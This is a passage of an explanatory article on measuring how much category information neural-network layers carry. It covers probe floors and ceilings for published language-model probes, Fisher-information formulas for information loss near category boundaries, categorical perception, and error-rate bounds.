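The network can perform worse even when the share stays stable. Its error was 3% above that of a reference method that knows τ² on the original data, and about twice the reference method's error on the shifted data. Part of this gap is unavoidable because the network has to infer τ² from less informative data, but it may also make poorer use of the information in its layers.

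The floor made more of a difference for scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. Garg tested whether its representations reflect how strongly a gene's activity varies between cells, beyond what measurement depth already predicts. On one dataset the probe scored 0.81, but measurement depth alone reached 0.60. On another the probe scored only 0.57, but the floor was also lower, at 0.13. The shares were nearly the same, at 57% and 52%.

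### Published language-model probes

Garg also calculated floors for four well-known claims about what language models represent. These floors use only the text or game moves that the model received, not the model itself. The ceiling is set to 1, the highest possible value. This is exact for Othello, because the moves determine the board. In the other cases, it can only make a positive share too low. Where the table has two values, they are for a smaller and a larger Llama-2 model.

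| Target | Floor | Probe | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places (R²) | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
| US places (R²) | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
| New York City places (R²) | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −17% / 4% |
| Othello, black/white/empty, linear probe (accuracy) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello, black/white/empty, nonlinear probe (accuracy) | 0.80 | 0.89 | 45% |
| Othello, mine/theirs/empty, linear probe (accuracy) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
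| Truth, from number comparisons to translations (accuracy) | 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 94% |
| User attributes (accuracy) | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | Headroom too small |

Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of places from a model's activations as it reads their names. Garg's floor is the score from predicting the coordinates using only counts of two- to four-character sequences in each name. Spelling predicts much of the variation in location, partly because some names include a state, but at the scale of the world or the US the probes predict most of the rest. In New York City, the larger model's score falls within the floor's 95% confidence interval, and the smaller model's falls below that interval. The New York City scores therefore don't show whether the probes use a map of the city or just borough names and numbers in the text.

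In Othello, placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues reported in 2022 that a network trained on sequences of moves represents the board. Garg's floor uses who placed each disc but ignores all flips. A linear probe for black, white and empty squares falls below this floor, so its accuracy is not evidence that the network tracks flips. Nanda and colleagues had instead labelled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe gets nearly every square right, which requires accounting for flips.

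Marks and Tegmark found directions in a model's activations that separate true statements from false ones. Garg's floor, which uses short sequences of words and characters, is near chance on most of their datasets but reaches 0.97 to 0.99 on comparisons of two numbers, where the wording reveals the answer. A high score from a probe trained and tested on those comparisons is therefore weak evidence that the activations encode truth. Transfer is better evidence because a text classifier trained on the number comparisons is at chance on Spanish-English translations, whereas the published probes reach 0.97.

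In other transfers, the wording cues reverse. One dataset repeats statements about cities with "not" inserted and the labels swapped, and the floor from the original statements drops to 0.35, well below chance. The share has no useful meaning there, so Garg compares the raw scores, which are 0.75 for the smaller model and 0.37 for the larger one.

Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a chat model. The probes' accuracies all lie within the confidence intervals of Garg's floors. The conversations came from language models playing users with a given attribute, so the attribute was visible in the text by design. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether the chat model forms a representation of its user. When Garg trained the text classifier on conversations from one language model and tested it on those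 from another, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so the classifier had relied partly on the writing style of the model that played the user.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) uses a linear probe to predict how demanding a question is on a six-level scale. The probe was 90% accurate, compared with a floor of 73% set by a classifier based on word frequencies. The probe therefore covers 88% of the range from chance to 100%, but 63% of the range from the floor to 100%.

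A dataset can also be designed to keep the raw-input baseline low. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes for the capabilities that a request calls for, using 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes identified the targeted property in 79% of cases, while the stronger text-only classifiers did so in about 62%.

### Errors in the ceiling and the floor

If the ceiling is too low, the share is too high by a factor of the true headroom divided by the estimated headroom. Suppose that layer B's ceiling of 1.20 bits came from a weak classifier and that the scans really carry 1.80 bits about the category. The headroom is then 1.60 bits instead of 1.00, and the true share is

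(1.10 − 0.20) / (1.80 − 0.20) = 56%

The weak classifier inflated the share from 56% to 90%. Layer A recovers 60%, so this error is enough to reverse the ranking. Layer A's ceiling equals H(Y), the maximum possible mutual information with the categories, so that ceiling can't be too low.

Garg's results contain a real case of this size. When Garg used linear readouts throughout, the estimated ceiling for the original meta-analysis data was 0.63, so a probe score of 0.60 gave a share of 0.95. With the exact ceiling of 0.82, the share is about 0.73. A linear readout of a layer can also score higher than a linear readout of the raw input, because the network can make information easier to extract, so the raw-input score is not an upper limit even for linear readouts. A share above 1 is a clear sign that the ceiling is too low.

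Underestimating the floor also inflates the share. If a better readout raised layer A's floor from 1.50 to 1.60 bits, its share would drop from 60% to 50%. The percentages for the published probes, except those for Othello, are approximate because Garg's ceiling of 1 lowers the share, while the floors may be underestimated, which would raise it.

When there is little headroom, small differences in the scores become large differences in the share. For user age, where the floor is 0.98, two published probes with accuracies of 0.98 and 0.96 have shares of 11% and −78%, calculated from unrounded values. In such cases the raw scores and their confidence intervals are more informative than the share.

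The result also depends on which features count as simple. Garg recommends choosing them before seeing the probe's scores and, if there is no obvious choice, reporting results for a series of increasingly rich sets. For a model that predicts properties of molecules, four such sets gave shares between 69% and 71% for one orbital energy and between 82% and 86% for another. The choice mattered much more in Othello, where the linear probe for black, white and empty squares recovers 33% of the headroom above a floor that uses only the move number and the square's position, but falls below the floor when the floor also uses who placed each disc.

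## Finding which inputs lose information

The coding cost, I(Y;S) − I(Y;R), is an average over inputs, so a good score can hide a large loss on some of them. In the earlier example with four inputs, the average loss was 0.091 bits, but the two clear inputs lost 0.105 bits each and the two doubtful ones 0.078. Computing this breakdown directly requires the true category probabilities, which nobody knows for photographs. For wide layers with a little noise, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal instead derive a formula based on two local quantities: how quickly the category probabilities change as the input changes, and how precisely the layer registers the change in input.

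### The feature space behind a layer

A photograph of a cat or a dog has thousands of pixels, but a few features, such as the shape of the ears and the length of the muzzle, may be enough to tell the animals apart. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal assume that the N units of a layer likewise depend on the input only through a small number K of features. With X(s) for the features of input s, the chain becomes

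Y → S → X → R

X is a set of coordinates for the layer's average activity. It is not an extra layer, and the network never computes it explicitly. For example, if hundreds of neurons each respond most strongly to lines of a particular tilt, their activities all depend on one number, the tilt of the line.

The coding cost now has two parts, neither of which can be negative:

I(Y;S) − I(Y;R) = [I(Y;S) − I(Y;X)] + [I(Y;X) − I(Y;R)]

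The first bracket is the information lost because the layer responds to the wrong features. A layer that depends only on the ears loses the most information on animals with ambiguous ears and an unmistakable muzzle. The second is the information lost because noise blurs the features. The wide-layer formula describes only the second loss, so a layer that does not respond to a relevant feature can still score well on this measure.

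### The wide-layer formula

For a single feature x, the formula is

I(Y;R) ≈ I(Y;X) − ½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] P(x) dx

F_cat and F_code are both Fisher informations, which measure how strongly a probability distribution changes when one of its parameters changes slightly.

The categorical Fisher information measures how strongly the category probabilities change with x:

F_cat(x) = Σ [P′(y|x)]² / P(y|x)

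The sum runs over the categories, and P′ is the derivative with respect to x. F_cat is large where a small change in x changes the odds between categories, and close to zero deep inside a category. It depends on the data and the choice of feature, but not on how the layer's units encode that feature.

The neural Fisher information measures how sensitive the layer's activity is to x, relative to the noise:

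F_code(x) = −∫ P(r|x) [∂² ln P(r|x) / ∂x²] dr

Its inverse limits how well anyone can recover x from the layer. By the Cramér-Rao bound, no unbiased estimate of x can have a variance below 1/F_code(x). If unit i has the average activity f_i(x) and independent Gaussian noise of variance σ², the expression simplifies to

F_code(x) = Σ f_i′(x)² / σ²

Steeper responses, more units and less noise therefore all increase F_code.

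The formula follows from the error in estimating x from the layer. This error, δ, has a variance of about 1/F_code(x), and the inferred category probabilities are those at x + δ instead of x. For small errors, the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities is about ½ δ² F_cat(x). Averaging over the errors gives a loss of ½ F_cat(x)/F_code(x) at x, and averaging over x gives the formula. Plotting this local loss, weighted by how common each x is, shows which inputs lose information.

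The argument requires small errors, so the layer must have many more units than features, or very little noise, so that each activity corresponds to a narrow range of x. The distributions must be smooth, and F_code must be finite, greater than zero and roughly proportional to the number of units. If the layer is injective and has no noise, F_code is infinite and the loss is zero.

The formula does not depend on the units of x. Measuring a muzzle in metres instead of centimetres multiplies both Fisher informations by 10,000 and leaves their ratio unchanged. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show that the same is true of any smooth, reversible change of coordinates.

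### Two overlapping categories

Suppose two equally likely categories have bell-shaped distributions of x, centred at +1 and −1, each with a variance of 1. The probability of the first category is then

P(+|x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

and the categorical Fisher information is F_cat(x) = 1 − tanh² x. The feature carries 0.337 nats about the category. Now suppose that a layer has ten units, each of which returns x plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. Each unit adds 1 to F_code, so F_code is 10 everywhere.

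| x | P(+\|x) | F_cat(x) | Local loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.0035 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

The same noise removes about fourteen times as much information at the boundary, x = 0, as at x = 2. Near the boundary, the two categories are almost equally likely, so a small error in x can change which one appears more likely. At x = 2, the category is almost certain with or without the error. About 48% of the inputs lie between −1 and 1, and they account for 81% of the lost information.

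Averaged over all inputs, the formula gives a loss of 0.0225 nats for ten units, close to the exact loss of 0.021 nats, which can be computed numerically in this simple case. The approximation is poor for a single unit, where the formula gives 0.225 nats and the exact loss is only 0.135.

### Several features

With K features, both Fisher informations become K × K matrices, and the trace of a matrix product replaces the ratio:

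I(Y;R) ≈ I(Y;X) − ½ ∫ tr[F_cat(x) F_code(x)⁻¹] P(x) dx

The entry of F_cat in row i and column j is Σ [∂P(y|x)/∂x_i] [∂P(y|x)/∂x_j] / P(y|x). F_code has the corresponding second derivatives of ln P(r|x).

The matrices show which directions the layer needs to be sensitive to. With two categories, F_cat has only one nonzero eigenvalue. Its eigenvector points in the direction in which the category probabilities change fastest, which is perpendicular to the boundary at points on it. Movement parallel to the boundary leaves the probabilities unchanged, so errors in that direction lose no information about the category. With M categories, at most M − 1 directions matter at any point.

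For example, suppose that only the first of two features affects the category, with an F_cat of 1. A layer with a sensitivity of 100 to the first feature and 1 to the second loses ½ × 1/100 = 0.005 nats at that point. A layer with a sensitivity of 10 to each feature loses 0.05 nats, although it is far better at telling inputs apart along the second feature.

### The best use of limited sensitivity

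Greater sensitivity everywhere would always reduce the information loss, but real networks have limited numbers of units and limited ranges of activity. The best distribution of sensitivity depends on which quantity is limited.

Suppose the average of F_code over the inputs must equal a constant c. Using a Lagrange multiplier λ for this constraint, one minimises

½ ∫ [F_cat(x)/F_code(x)] P(x) dx + λ [∫ F_code(x) P(x) dx − c]

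Setting the derivative with respect to F_code(x) to zero gives −F_cat(x)/(2F_code(x)²) + λ = 0, and so

F_code(x) = √(F_cat(x)/(2λ))

The best sensitivity is proportional to the square root of F_cat. It rises towards the boundary, but less steeply than F_cat, because each further increase in sensitivity at the same point removes less of the loss than the one before.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal also consider limiting the information the layer carries about the feature. When noise is low, this information equals half the average of ln F_code(x), plus a constant. Replacing F_code by its logarithm in the constraint changes the condition to −F_cat(x)/(2F_code(x)²) + λ/F_code(x) = 0. The best F_code is now proportional to F_cat itself. This version corresponds to the information bottleneck with a large weight on category information.

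The table compares the square-root and matching solutions to a layer with uniform sensitivity, using the two overlapping categories. The square-root solution has the same average F_code as the uniform layer. The matching solution has the same average ln F_code as the uniform layer, and therefore the same geometric mean of F_code.

| | Uniform | Square root | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| F_code at x = 0 | 10 | 16.5 | 37.7 |
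| F_code at x = 1 | 10 | 10.7 | 15.8 |
| F_code at x = 2 | 10 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Average F_code | 10 | 10 | 16.9 |
| Geometric mean of F_code | 10 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Loss according to the formula (nats) | 0.0225 | 0.0184 | 0.0133 |

The matching solution has the smallest loss here partly because its average sensitivity is higher. Scaled down to an average of 10, it would lose 0.0225 nats, the same as with uniform sensitivity, and would have too little sensitivity away from the boundary. Matching also pushes F_code towards zero deep inside the categories, where the assumption of small errors eventually fails.

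Another weakness of the square-root rule is that its optimum depends on the coordinates. Stretching the x-axis in some places and squeezing it in others changes the average of F_code, which leads to a different optimum for the same network. The matching rule gives the same answer in all coordinates. Nobody knows which constraint best describes an ordinary trained network, which is limited by its weights, units and training time. For typical constraints, however, the optimal F_code increases with F_cat, so the theory's predictions about where a layer should be sensitive are more robust than its predictions about how sensitive it should be.

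### Categorical perception

Higher sensitivity near a category boundary means that the layer's activity changes more there for a given change in the input. The representation is therefore stretched near boundaries and compressed inside categories. This geometry underlies categorical perception, which psychologists first observed in speech.

Alvin Liberman and colleagues (1957) synthesised a series of sounds that ran in equal steps from "ba" to "da". American listeners could tell a "ba" from a "da" more easily than they could tell apart two versions of "ba", even when the acoustic difference was the same. Researchers later found similar effects for musical intervals, colours and morphed faces.

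Psychologists express how easily a listener can tell two stimuli apart as d′, the distance between them in standard deviations of the noise. If the listener makes the best possible use of the layer, a small step δx gives

d′ = |δx| √F_code(x)

With the sensitivities in the table, a step at the boundary is 1.9 times as easy to detect as one of the same size at x = 2 under the square-root rule, and 3.8 times as easy under the matching rule.

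The stretching also makes the predicted probabilities more reliable. The variance of the best estimate of P(+|x) is P′(+|x)²/F_code(x). At the boundary in the example, raising F_code from 10 to 16.5 reduces the standard deviation of this estimate from 0.16 to 0.12. The estimate for an input slightly to one side of the boundary is then less likely to fall on the other side.

Experiments have always found that listeners discriminate sounds better than early theories predicted. Those theories held that listeners distinguish sounds only by the labels they give them, so they could not tell apart two sounds with the same label. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal explain the better discrimination by assuming that listeners compare the activity of earlier layers. Learning has made this activity differ more between sounds near the category boundary, but the layers still encode some differences within each category.

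### Why the peak can lie off the boundary

One would expect F_cat to peak where the two categories are equally likely. This is true of the two categories above, but not in general. For two categories,

F_cat(x) = P(+|x) P(−|x) [L′(x)]²

where L(x) = ln [P(+|x)/P(−|x)] is the log odds. The product of the probabilities is largest at the boundary. The slope of the log odds may be steeper somewhere else, and if so, the peak moves in that direction.

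Suppose the category at −1 still has a standard deviation of 1, but the one at +1 now has a standard deviation of 2. The boundary between them is then at x = 0.24, where F_cat is 0.51. Further right, the density of the narrow category falls more and more steeply, so each step changes the odds by more. F_cat therefore rises to a peak of 0.70 at x = 0.81. Beyond that, the wider category is so probable that the shrinking product of the two categories' probabilities outweighs the steeper slope.

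The displacement is usually smaller. With standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9, the boundary lies at −0.09 and the peak at about 0.01. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal conclude that the peak stays close to the boundary when the distributions are reasonably compact and similar in shape. If one category is much more spread out than the other, the peak can lie far from the boundary. A sensitivity peak slightly to one side of the boundary therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a fault in the network.

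### Gaussian categories and handwritten digits

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal tested whether trained networks develop this pattern. In their first experiment, the inputs were points in a plane, drawn from three overlapping Gaussian categories. The network had two hidden layers of 32 sigmoid units, whose outputs rise smoothly from 0 to 1. Each unit in the second hidden layer had independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 times the square root of the unit's average activity. Because the researchers chose the distributions, they could calculate F_cat exactly. Because the noise was independent, they could also easily calculate F_code as a sum over the units.

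After training, F_code resembled F_cat. Its largest eigenvalue was highest along the category boundaries, and the corresponding direction ran across them. During training, the second eigenvalue shrank relative to the first, except where all three categories overlap and two directions matter. The comparison was only visual, so it does not show whether the square-root rule, the matching rule or some other relation fits best. An earlier version of the experiment, with one hidden layer of 32 units, gave similar results.

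In the second experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units learned to classify the MNIST digits. The second hidden layer had the same type of noise, with a factor of 0.1 instead of 0.3. Nobody knows the relevant features of handwritten digits, so the researchers created a path of images along which a single number can serve as x. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and moved in steps between the compressed versions of a 4 and a 9. Reconstructing each step gave 31 images that gradually turn from one digit into the other, whereas mixing the pixels directly would only have superimposed the two digits.

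After training, F_code averaged over ten runs was highest where the network's prediction switched from 4 to 9. The activities of many individual units also changed most steeply there. A path from 1 to 7 gave the same result, as did a network with four hidden layers.

F_cat is unknown for these images, so the second experiment does not test whether the two Fisher informations match. One can estimate F_cat from the network's own output probabilities, but it then describes the categories as the network sees them. The calculation itself is simple. Suppose the probability of a 9 rises from 0.4 to 0.6 between two neighbouring images, and that the layer separates them with a d′ of 2. With one step on the path as the unit of x,

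F_cat ≈ 0.2² / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.16

F_code ≈ 2² = 4

local loss ≈ ½ × 0.16/4 = 0.02 nats

Elsewhere on the path, the probability might rise only from 0.05 to 0.06. With a d′ of 1, the local loss there is about 0.001 nats, even though the layer separates these images less well. Calculating the total loss also requires knowing how often each kind of image occurs, which an artificial path between two digits does not show.

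### Cosine distance and the effect of depth

F_code is hard to calculate for deep networks, so in *Categorical Perception* Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal had used the cosine distance between the activities for neighbouring images:

distance = 1 − (r₁ · r₂) / (‖r₁‖ ‖r₂‖)

For small steps, the cosine distance is about half the squared angle between the two activities, so it grows with the square of the step, as F_code(x) δx² does. It also allows comparisons between layers with different numbers of units. In the later MNIST experiment, the cosine distance and F_code had almost the same shape along the path after rescaling. However, the cosine distance ignores changes in the activity's overall strength. If one image produces the activities (1, 2) and the next produces (2, 4), the distance is zero, although an observer might easily tell them apart even with noise.

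*Categorical Perception* used this distance to compare the layers of several trained networks. The first had three hidden layers of 256 units and classified MNIST digits. The researchers created paths of 50 images between 4,500 pairs of different digits, then discarded paths that passed through a third digit or had their boundary too close to one end. When they aligned the remaining 1,650 paths at the boundary and averaged them, the distance peaked there in all three layers, and the peak was more pronounced in the deeper layers.

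The results were more varied for a convolutional network that distinguished cats from dogs with about 95% accuracy. An image generator produced series of images that went from a dog to a cat, to another cat, to another dog and back to the first dog. The last hidden layer separated neighbouring images almost only where the species changed. In the early layers, separation had no clear peak there and mostly followed differences between the pixels. In one series, these layers responded most strongly when the dog's tongue came out.

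A second measure, the categoricality index, requires no paths. It compares the distances between images of the same class with the distances between images of different classes, and it increases as the two distributions overlap less. The researchers calculated it for VGG16, a 2014 network with 16 layers of weights that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The index was about the same in the first few layers as in an untrained network, and it was highest in the last two hidden layers.

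This change in geometry with depth suggests that noise of a given relative size would destroy less category information if added in a later layer. The experiments did not measure this loss, but a related test with dropout gave a consistent result. In a network with two hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, switching off 70% of the input values greatly reduced accuracy, while switching off 70% of the units in the second hidden layer reduced it only slightly.

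### Stretching as evidence of category learning

Another group found the same stretching without assuming any noise. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, measure how much a layer magnifies a small patch of input space. They calculate the matrix

g_ij = Σ (∂f_k/∂x_i)(∂f_k/∂x_j)

where the sum runs over the layer's units k, and take the square root of its determinant as the magnification. If every unit has independent Gaussian noise of variance σ², F_code is g/σ², so the two approaches describe the same geometry.

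Zavatone-Veth and colleagues prove that for infinitely wide layers with random weights, the magnification depends only on an input's distance from the origin. An untrained network of this kind therefore magnifies areas without regard to the boundaries between classes. After training, small networks magnified the areas along the boundaries in two-dimensional tasks, and deep residual networks behaved similarly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The idea goes back to 1999, when Shun-ichi Amari and Si Wu proposed improving support vector machines, an older type of classifier, by magnifying the space near the boundary.

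Magnification is only a rough guide to information loss because it combines all directions. In the earlier example with two features, the layer with sensitivities of 100 and 1 magnifies areas as much as the layer with sensitivities of 10 and 10, but one loses ten times as much category information as the other.

Stretching also doesn't prove that a network has learned the categories from labels. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues observed it in a network trained with Barlow Twins, a method that trains a network, without labels, to represent two distorted versions of an image similarly. Images of the same class may form natural groups that such training can separate.

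*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) examined six language models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. The models read sentences containing the numbers from 4 to 20, and Cacioli measured the cosine distances between the hidden states for different numbers. The distances generally followed the difference between the numbers' logarithms, but pairs on opposite sides of 10 were further apart than this rule predicts. In all six models, the step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average of the other steps. There was no such jump at 15, and the effect was much larger at 100.

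Yet only two of the models, Gemma and Qwen, put the boundary at or near 10 when asked to separate one-digit numbers from longer ones. The models also showed no extra distance between temperatures on either side of the boundary between cold and hot, at about 22 °C, where the category changes but the number of digits does not. Cacioli concludes that a break in the format of the input is enough to produce the extra distance. A test of whether category learning caused it should therefore compare the trained network with an untrained one, and the category boundary with other breaks in the input.

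These results do not test the wide-layer formula. The formula assumes that category probabilities change smoothly, but the number of digits changes abruptly between 9 and 10. Cacioli also measured distances rather than F_code. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal calculated F_code only for small, fully connected networks with up to four hidden layers.

### Correlated noise and the missing check on the loss

All these calculations of F_code assume that the noise in different units is independent. Noise that enters an early layer spreads to many units in the next, so their fluctuations are correlated. For Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each unit and correlation matrix C, the neural Fisher information for one feature is

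F_code(x) = f′(x)ᵀ C⁻¹ f′(x) / σ²

where f′(x) is the list of the units' slopes. Suppose that two units have noise of variance 1. If both have a slope of 1 and their noise is independent, F_code is 2. With a correlation of 0.5 it drops to 1.33, because averaging the units no longer removes as much noise. If one slope is 1 and the other −1, the same correlation raises F_code to 4, since subtracting one activity from the other cancels part of the shared noise. The cosine distance between the average activities is the same with and without the correlation, so it can't detect either effect.

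Correlations can also undermine the formula itself, because adding units may no longer make the errors small. If N units all have a slope of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.1, F_code is N/(0.9 + 0.1N). It reaches 9.2 with 100 units and never exceeds 10, however wide the layer is. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal exclude such cases from their derivation and leave correlated noise to future work.

They also did not compare the formula's prediction with a direct estimate of I(Y;R). The three Gaussian categories would suit this test because I(Y;X) and F_cat are known exactly. One could train a flexible readout on the noisy layer and check whether its held-out cross-entropy exceeds H(Y|X) by the predicted amount. In the example with ten units, the predicted loss is only 0.0225 nats, so the readout's error could be no more than a few thousandths of a nat. Raising the noise would make the loss easier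 to measure but the formula less accurate.

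## What the measure says about errors and other qualities of features

A layer's category information limits how often the best possible readout guesses the wrong category, but it does not determine the error rate. It also does not measure other qualities people want from features, such as robustness and usefulness for new tasks.

### From information to error rates

Let e be the lowest error rate that any readout can reach from a layer. The ideal readout picks the most probable category for each activity, so e is the average probability of all the other categories. Fano's inequality relates e to the remaining uncertainty in bits:

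H(Y|R) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(M − 1)

Here h(e) = e log₂(1/e) + (1 − e) log₂(1/(1 − e)). The proof in *Quantum information theory* splits the uncertainty about the category into two parts. Learning whether the best guess is right takes at most h(e) bits on average. If the guess is wrong, which happens in a fraction e of cases, M − 1 categories are left, and learning the right one takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits. A layer that leaves a lot of uncertainty therefore cannot support a very low error rate.

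In the other direction, the bound used earlier for two categories holds for any number of them:

e ≤ ½ H(Y|R)

Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, credit this bound to several earlier papers. The proof starts with a single activity, for which the best guess is wrong with probability q. If q is at most ½, the uncertainty is at least h(q), because anyone who knows the category also knows whether the guess is right. The curve h(q) bulges upwards from 0 at q = 0 to 1 bit at q = ½, so it never falls below the straight line 2q. If q is above ½, every category has a probability of at most 1 − q, so the uncertainty is at least log₂(1/(1 − q)), which is also more than 2q. Averaging over the activities gives the bound.

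For ten classes and H(Y|R) = 0.5 bits, Fano's inequality becomes h(e) + 3.17e ≥ 0.5, so e is at least about 5.8%. The upper bound is 25%. Both extremes are possible:

- Every activity gives one class a probability of 94.2% and each of the other nine about 0.64%. The best guess is wrong 5.8% of the time.
- Half of the activities identify the class with certainty, and the other half leave two classes equally likely. The best guess is wrong 25% of the time.

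With the same 0.5 bits, the lower limit would be 11.0% for two classes and 3.0% for 1,000, while the upper limit stays at 25%. Above 1 bit, the rule of one half becomes loose, and at 2 bits it allows an error rate of 100%. *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (2012) presents Fano's bound alongside Kovalevskij's piecewise linear bound. At 2 bits, Kovalevskij's bound limits the error rate to 75%, which is the rate when four classes are equally likely.

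A trained readout's cross-entropy is at least H(Y|R) on average, so half the cross-entropy in bits is also an upper bound on e. In the earlier ten-class example, 0.25 nats is 0.36 bits, so the best achievable error is at most 18%. The readout's own test error usually gives a tighter limit. The cross-entropy cannot replace H(Y|R) in Fano's inequality, because a high cross-entropy may be due to the readout rather than the features.

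### When information and accuracy disagree

Suppose layer A is the second of the two extreme cases, with 0.5 bits of remaining uncertainty and an error rate of 25%. In layer B, from another network, the best guess is wrong 10% of the time for every activity, and the other nine classes are equally likely. This leaves 0.79 bits of uncertainty. Layer A therefore carries 0.29 bits more information about the category, even though its best readout makes 2.5 times as many errors.

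Such reversals are possible whenever the two ranges of error rates overlap. Layer A is guaranteed to have the lower error only if layer B leaves more than 1.60 bits of uncertainty, because only then does Fano's limit exceed 25%. Within one network, a reversal is impossible if each layer receives its data only from the one before. Any guess that can be made from a later layer can also be made from an earlier one, so neither the information nor the best achievable accuracy can rise with depth. One can still fall while the other stays the same, as in the four-input example, where merging inputs reduced the information but not the accuracy.

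Other measures of uncertainty follow the error rate more closely. One is the probability that a guess drawn at random from P(Y|r) would be wrong. If this probability is 25% for ten classes, then e is between 13.5% and 25%, by a bound of Cover and Hart that Sason and Verdú list. Sason and Verdú study a family of entropies with an adjustable order. Order 1 is Shannon's entropy, and the infinite order determines e exactly. A user who cares only about the top guess should therefore measure the error directly.

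### Qualities the score ignores

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, list four properties that a representation for classification should have. I(Y;R) measures only the first, which is that the representation is informative about the category. The other three are that it contains no unnecessary detail, allows a simple decision rule, and is robust to small disturbances of the input.

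To count the unnecessary detail, one can split the information that a layer carries about the input:

I(S;R) = I(Y;R) + I(S;R|Y)

The last term is the information the layer carries about the input beyond its category. In the earlier example with eight photographs, a layer that keeps all of them distinct carries 3 bits about the input, 2 of which aren't needed to identify the species. A layer that outputs only the species carries just the 1 bit needed. Both layers get the maximum score of 1 bit.

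The score also does not measure how many labelled examples a readout needs. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, plot a readout's validation loss against the size of its training set. Mutual information describes this curve only at unlimited data. They propose fixing a target loss instead and measuring either the number of examples needed to reach it or the total excess loss along the way. Suppose a readout of one layer reaches a loss of 0.30 nats after 100 examples and levels off at 0.25, while a readout of another layer takes 20,000 examples to reach 0.30 but levels off at 0.10. If both final readouts are ideal and the categories are the same, the second layer carries 0.15 nats more information, but the first is more useful when only a few hundred labels are available.

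A score applies only to the data used to compute it. Suppose 90% of the cats in a collection are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. A layer that encodes only the background then carries 0.531 bits about the species, while one that encodes ear shape, which indicates the correct species 85% of the time, carries 0.390. In a new collection taken entirely indoors, the first layer carries no information about the species, while the second still carries 0.390 bits if ear shape is as reliable as before.

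Features that suit one set of labels may be poor for another. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues, 2025), the researchers trained networks on MNIST digits with entirely random labels, then trained a classifier on the hidden layer to predict the correct labels. This classifier was less accurate than one trained on the hidden layer of an untrained network with random weights, so learning the random labels had made the features worse for predicting the correct ones.

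### Information that the network does not use

A layer may carry category information that has no effect on the network's output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer trained to count between one and ten black shapes, which it did with 100% accuracy. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes a vector, called a token, for each patch. Another token, CLS, collects information for the final classification.

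Huang and Chang trained linear probes to read the count from individual tokens. They also used activation patching, which copies a token's activity from one image's run into another's and checks whether the prediction changes. In the final layers, probes read the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but replacing one of these tokens no longer changed the prediction. Probes on the CLS token passed 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but patching it had the expected effect only in the final layers.

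The opposite also occurred in the middle layers, where probes recovered little about the count from the object tokens. Yet copying the token of a square from an image with two objects into an image with one changed the prediction from one to two, even though the square was in both images. The object tokens may still have contained the count, because linear probes trained on only 750 images could have missed it. The result for the final layers does not have this weakness, since a successful probe shows that the information was present.

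*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, a probe was 100% accurate in all 32 layers, while the causal effect was concentrated around layer 5. When a score is at its maximum in every layer, it cannot be used to locate where the network uses the information. Amnesic probing tests whether the network uses the information that a probe finds, by removing that information and measuring the change in behaviour. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), such experiments found that a property's probe accuracy need not correlate with its importance for the task. The change in behaviour is hard to interpret unless the removal is complete and leaves unrelated information intact.

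### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck charges a layer for everything it retains about the input. It minimises

I(S;R) − β I(Y;R)

where β sets the value of category information. Adding the constant β I(Y;S), as Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal do, and then dividing by β changes the value but not which layer is best:

I(S;R)/β + [I(Y;S) − I(Y;R)]

The term in brackets is the coding cost. If I(S;R) is finite, the first term vanishes as β grows, so the only remaining aim is to maximise I(Y;R). Tishby, Pereira and Bialek start from mutual information and obtain the KL divergence between P(Y|s) and P(Y|r) as the measure of distortion, whereas Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal start from a KL divergence and obtain mutual information.

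The table applies the objective to the eight photographs. Lower values are better.

| Layer's output | I(S;R) | I(Y;R) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Species half of the time at random, otherwise a blank | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5β |
| Species | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| Photograph's number | 3 | 1 | 3 − β |

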